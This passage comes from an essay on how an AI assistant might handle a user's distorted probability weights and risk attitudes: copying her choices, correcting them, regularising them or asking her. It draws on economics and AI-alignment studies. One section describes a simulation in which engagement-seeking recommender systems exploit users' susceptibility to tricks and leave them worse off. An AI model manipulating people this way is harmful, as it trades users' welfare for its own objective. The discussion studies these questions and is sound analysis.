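| Correct beliefs and weights | Buys neither | Buys neither | Buys both |
| Explain and ask | Elena decides | Probably buys neither | Probably buys both |

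The person in the last column might use a $1,000 win to pay for a course worth $5,000 to her, and a $1,000 loss might also make her lose her lease, for a total loss of $4,000. Both purchases would then make sense at the true odds.

Copying requires the least knowledge, since the assistant only has to know what a person does in similar situations. If the person has the odds wrong, the assistant repeats her error, which costs her an average of $30 for each ticket and $20 for the insurance. Copying can also fail Elena, who has the odds right. If an assistant bought her a ticket every week, it would copy each decision, but after two years it would have made a set of bets that she would have refused as a single gamble.

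An assistant that corrects only beliefs must know the true odds and how much of a person's behavior comes from misjudging them. If it mistakes Elena's probability weighting for a false belief, it will refuse to buy tickets she would still want after seeing the odds. It could also mistake a false belief for weighting, and then it will keep buying tickets for someone who would stop if they knew the odds.

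To correct weights too, the assistant needs a good estimate of utility that is separate from the weights. It could mistake a person's real need for a distortion, turn down the insurance to save $30, and leave them with a 1% chance of losing $4,000.

Asking lets the person say for herself whether her probability weighting is a mistake or a preference, but it takes up her time, and the explanation can influence her answer. An assistant could tell Elena that the ticket has a 1% chance of paying $1,000, or that 100 such tickets would cost $4,000 and win back about $1,000 on average. Both descriptions are accurate, but if she would buy the ticket after hearing the first and decline it after hearing the second, her decision depends partly on the assistant's wording.

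### Inferring with one theory and advising with another

The best-developed method for correcting weights comes from health economics. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose using prospect theory to work out what people value and expected utility to decide what is best for them. They fit a model with utility, probability weighting and loss aversion to a person's answers, then keep only the utility function.

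They started from the fact that two standard ways of measuring utility disagree. Suppose a researcher wants to know how bad it is to live with chronic pain, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. One method asks a patient what chance of full health, with death otherwise, would be as good as living with the pain. If she answers 90%, the utility of life with the pain is 0.90 under expected utility theory. The other method fixes the chance and asks which state of health would be as good as the gamble. The same patient might name life with the pain when the chance is 85%, which implies a utility of 0.85.

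Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to loss aversion. In the first question, the patient treats her present health as the starting point, so death is a loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, she weights the 90% chance of full health as 71% and the 10% chance of death as 17%, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. Her answer then implies

u = 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17) = 0.65

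In the second question she sees every outcome as a gain compared with death, so only probability weighting affects her answer. She treats the 85% chance as 65%, so the utility is again 0.65. In Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment, such corrections removed the discrepancies between the two methods.

The corrected figure can change the advice. Suppose a treatment offers this patient an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. Since 0.80 is more than 0.65, the method recommends the treatment. But she has just told the researcher she would refuse any treatment with less than a 90% chance of success.

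The examples Bleichrodt and colleagues give concern public health systems, where officials must divide a budget among treatments using surveys of people they will never meet. They did not intend the method for overruling a patient. Sugden (2022) points out in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that they preferred to ask people to reconsider inconsistent answers, and offered the correction as a "quick and dirty" substitute. A personal assistant can usually go back and ask, so by their argument it has less reason to correct Elena silently than a health ministry has to correct a survey.

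### Learning values without learning weaknesses

Another drawback of estimating a person's distortions in order to remove them is that anyone who knows the distortions can exploit the person. A seller who knows Elena's weights can charge her $60 for a ticket that pays $10 on average. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) therefore argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that an AI system should learn what people value directly, instead of learning their biases first and then inferring their values from their behavior.

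They illustrate the danger with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day. Each video has five features related to what people enjoy, such as its genre, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Let D be the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and T the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on her. Then

chance of watching to the end = exp(−D² − T²)

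benefit to the user = 10 − 100D²

The tricks affect whether she watches but not how much she benefits. A negative benefit means she would have been better off doing something else.

A system that knew users' tastes and weaknesses, and tried only to get videos watched, succeeded about 77% of the time and left users with an average benefit of about −2.4. A system that always chose the video closest to the user's tastes got only 46% of its videos watched, but users gained about 3. Among the systems trying to get videos watched, the one that initially knew only users' tastes did the least harm, but its users became worse off as it learned which tricks worked on them.

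That decline suggests that the systems' goal mattered more than what they knew at the start. Every system that pursued completed views left users worse off, including the one that at first knew only what users liked. A system that knows Elena's weights is dangerous mainly if it profits from selling her tickets, and much less so if it is paid to look after her money.

The simulation also labels every feature in advance as a taste or a trick, but nobody has labeled Elena's $67 that way. Gorman and Armstrong accept Armstrong and Mindermann's point that such labels can't be inferred from behavior alone. So their advice to learn preferences directly leaves open whether extra weight on a 1% chance is one of those preferences.

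### Is there an undistorted chooser underneath?

Correcting someone's probability weights seems to assume that she already has real preferences, hidden by the distortion. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that many economists have made this assumption without noticing. They describe the assumed person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and object that no psychological theory explains how the inner agent would form its preferences.

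In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would typically sell it for no less than $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. The difference looks unreasonable, since both groups could go home with the same things, but that doesn't make either value correct. The Allais choices raise the same problem, since expected utility doesn't imply which of the two choices a person should change.

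Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, many customers fail to pick the cheapest of several complicated tariffs for identical electricity. An outsider can identify the better option without guessing at anyone's hidden preferences, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Sugden adds that people can have false beliefs, but that participants in lottery experiments clearly know the odds they seem to distort. The objection therefore applies mainly to correcting probability weights, and only slightly to correcting false beliefs.

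The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their main targets, defended purified preferences as a way to measure welfare but had serious reservations about using them to steer people. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticize. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defense based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasoned her way to them. An adviser can then ask what Elena would prefer if her preferences were coherent, without assuming that an inner rational agent already has those preferences.

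This avoids the hidden chooser, but Elena's preferences can be made coherent in more than one way. An adviser could fit prospect theory to her choices and then remove the probability weighting, as Bleichrodt and colleagues would. In the resulting model, she values every dollar equally, so the adviser declines the $40 ticket. The adviser could instead fit expected utility directly to what she pays for the ticket. In that model, she loves large prizes, so the adviser buys it. Both models satisfy the axioms. Sugden mentions the second method as an obvious alternative and notes that it might even match a person's actual choices better.

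Sugden's solution is to give up the claim that either version is what the person truly wants. The adviser adjusts a client's preferences to get a consistent basis for decisions, and takes responsibility for the adjustment. Sugden calls this "regularisation". A financial adviser might do this with a client's answers to a risk questionnaire. The client expects a coherent investment plan that reflects her attitudes, even if she doesn't know what model the adviser uses.

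This also seems the most defensible form of correction for Elena's assistant, provided that it tells her. It could say, "I ignore extra weight on small chances when I buy things for you," which is a rule she can accept or reject. It has no evidence for the claim "You don't really want this ticket." *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies a related choice in designing any such rule. The assistant can treat what is good for a person as independent of how her options are presented, or it can defer to what she chooses. If the price Elena is willing to pay for a ticket depends on how it is presented, the assistant can't fully do both.

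### Proxies and tools

How far an assistant should defer to its user may depend on its job. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, compares two models. A proxy represents its user and should take risks as she would. An off-the-shelf tool does tasks for her with an attitude to risk that its developers have set or tightly limited. If Elena's assistant negotiates in her name, other people will take its decisions as hers, so it should act as a proxy. A retirement fund is more like a tool, because savers choose it for its results.

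The two models also reflect different views of why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a risky bet with a cautious client's savings, and it pays off. If caution was only the client's method for making money, she has lost nothing she values. If she also cares about keeping her savings safe, the adviser has harmed her even though she is richer. Correcting Elena's weights is much easier to justify on the first view, because an assistant that knows a better method could use it.

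Clatterbuck and colleagues lean toward tools, partly because they doubt that developers can measure an individual's risk attitude precisely. They suggest offering a menu, as pension providers do. In their example, savers choose among portfolios with 30%, 60% or 80% in stocks, and see the average return and the worst loss for each. The menu has no all-stock portfolio, and developers could likewise let an AI system adapt to its user within limits. For Elena, the limit might be a monthly cap on lottery tickets, which would restrain her spending without anyone having to decide whether she is making a mistake.

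When developers don't know a user's attitude to risk, they need a default. Buchak argues that someone deciding for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude unless she knows otherwise. For example, a carpool driver would need everyone's permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to arrive late because she stopped to fix the seatbelts. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that excessive caution also harms people by depriving them of gains they would have wanted to pursue. A default that treats losses as worse than missed gains already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

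Clatterbuck and colleagues also rank the evidence a system might learn from, trusting people's actual behavior more than their hypothetical choices, and their general descriptions of themselves more than their rankings of lotteries. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, people's answers about how willing they were to take risks predicted their behavior fairly reliably. But different lottery tasks often give conflicting results about which of two people is more cautious. They therefore propose starting with a question answered on a scale from 0 to 10 and sorting users into five classes. A travel assistant might get the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest one hour before.

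No single score on that scale fits Elena well. She takes risks that most people would refuse when they offer a small chance of a large prize, but she also pays heavily to avoid small risks of loss. A score of 5 would average these tendencies, so it wouldn't describe her choices in either case.

The ranking also favors evidence that predicts behavior, even when it doesn't explain that behavior. Past purchases may predict future ones well because the same false belief lies behind all of them. Lottery questions with stated odds are poorer predictors, but they rule out false beliefs about those odds. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to separate risk weighting from errors about probability. An assistant needs evidence from both purchases and lottery questions if it is going to correct someone's probability weighting, though it can ignore the distinction if it only copies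 their choices.

### Past choices or written instructions

People could also tell an assistant how to handle risk. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether this works better than showing the assistant their past choices. The 267 subjects each made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Later they made 13 similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted this second set from either the first set or the instructions.

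| Basis for the prediction | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions the AI wrote from the person's past choices | 73% |
| The person's past choices | 74% |
| An expected-utility model fitted to those choices | 75% |

Past choices did better than people's own instructions by three percentage points, and just two choices could be enough to match the instructions if they weren't easy. AI-written instructions did almost as well as the choices, so the main problem seems to be that people describe their preferences poorly. People often wrote about the "highest" payoff and the "chance" of getting it, while the AI wrote more about expected value.

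The advantage of past choices over instructions was larger for people who made more Allais-type choices. Among those who made none, the two methods did about equally well. Each Allais-type choice, up to four, lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with instructions and 2.6 points with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who make these choices have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility only has to describe how much she values money, but Elena would also have to describe how she treats probabilities.

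When subjects had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, and one was better, only 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably different from guessing. So if an assistant asks Elena whether to follow her habits or her instructions, she may not choose the agent that predicts her best.

Whether an AI follows a person's choices or their instructions also depends on which model the developer uses. When the two favored different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. A person who writes "don't let me overpay for longshots" after years of buying them could get different treatment from the two models.

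### What a matching score rewards

Ellis and Huang's score counts a prediction as correct if it matches what the person later chose. This is a sensible measure of prediction, but using it to judge how well an assistant serves people would reward copying their mistakes. Suppose 100 people wrongly believe that Elena's ticket has a 6.7% chance of winning. An assistant that buys each of them a ticket for $40 gets a perfect score, and they together lose an average of $3,000. An assistant that knows the true odds and buys no tickets scores zero.

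Stating the odds removes that error from the experiment, but people can still misjudge the lotteries. If someone misjudges a complicated lottery the same way twice, an agent that repeats her misjudgment gets credit for it. An agent also scores lower if it obeys an instruction to choose better than she does. Ellis and Huang note that when a person's stated wishes and actual choices differ, her true preferences may be unclear, which makes it harder to evaluate an agent.

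Insurance systems can have the same problem. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) created three imaginary customers with low, medium and high tolerance for risk, and scored AI systems on how often they picked the health plan that matched each customer's tolerance. A system that picks the most protective plan for a cautious customer would do well on this test, whether her caution comes from a real inability to pay large bills or from an exaggerated idea of how often people get sick. The robot simulation by Tung and colleagues likewise judged actions by users' own distorted valuations.

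A better test would give people accurate odds and a clear explanation after they choose, let them revise, and score the assistant against the revised choice. The test would still favor whichever choice the explanation encouraged, so testers would need to try several explanations. If people revise in the same direction whichever explanation they get, an assistant has some grounds for making that correction on its own.

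### When correction is safe

An assistant should replace a person's probabilities with its own only if its own are better. Better probabilities are easy to get for a lottery, because the operator publishes the odds. In most decisions the assistant has only a forecast, which may be no better than the person's own judgment.

Elena may know things that no public forecast includes, such as how carefully she drives or that her kitchen wiring sparks. An assistant that sees her buy extra fire insurance should ask whether she knows of a fire hazard at home before it concludes that she overweights small risks.

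A forecaster's track record also provides little evidence of how well it estimates the chances of very rare events. Suppose an AI system assigns a 1% chance to each of 300 independent disasters. If it is right, there is a 5% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance is only 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that none happens. Even if none happened, that would be weak evidence about which figure is correct, though insurance is worth twice as much at 1% as at 0.5%.

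Someone who seems to overweight a small probability may also be sensibly allowing for error in the forecast. If there is a 90% chance that the risk to Elena's property is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 25%, the overall risk is 3.4%. Insurance that pays $1,000 is then worth $34 on average, and buying it for $30 is reasonable without any probability weighting. An assistant that used only its best guess of 1% would wrongly cancel the insurance.

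Mistakes about risk can also have unequal consequences. Someone who underestimates a flood risk may lose her house, while someone who overestimates it only pays too much for insurance. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, connects such asymmetries to the weights people give uncertain events. Many decision aids separately measure how much a person values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is, then combine the two, an approach Weber considers too simple. If Elena leans toward the higher figure to protect herself from the worse error, an assistant that "corrects" the figure removes a precaution.

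Small errors of this kind add up when a system acts many times. Suppose Elena's delivery robot can take a shortcut that saves $5 but has a 0.1% chance of causing $2,000 of damage. The average damage is $2, so a system without probability weighting takes the shortcut. Elena gives the worst 0.1% of outcomes a weight of about 1.1%, so the risk feels to her like a $22 loss and she would avoid the shortcut. If the estimates are right, her caution wastes an average of $3 per trip. If the chance of damage is really 0.3%, the average damage is $6 and she was right to avoid the shortcut. The damage figure may also leave out injury to a passerby, who never agreed to Elena's attitude to risk or the one the robot uses.

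Elena might therefore want her assistant to stop buying longshots but stay extra cautious about disasters. Buchak's defense of risk weighting fits this combination better than it fits Elena's current habits. A system that describes her with a single γ can't produce this combination, because setting γ to 1 would make the assistant stop buying the insurance as well as the lottery tickets. The assistant would have to ask her about gains and losses separately.
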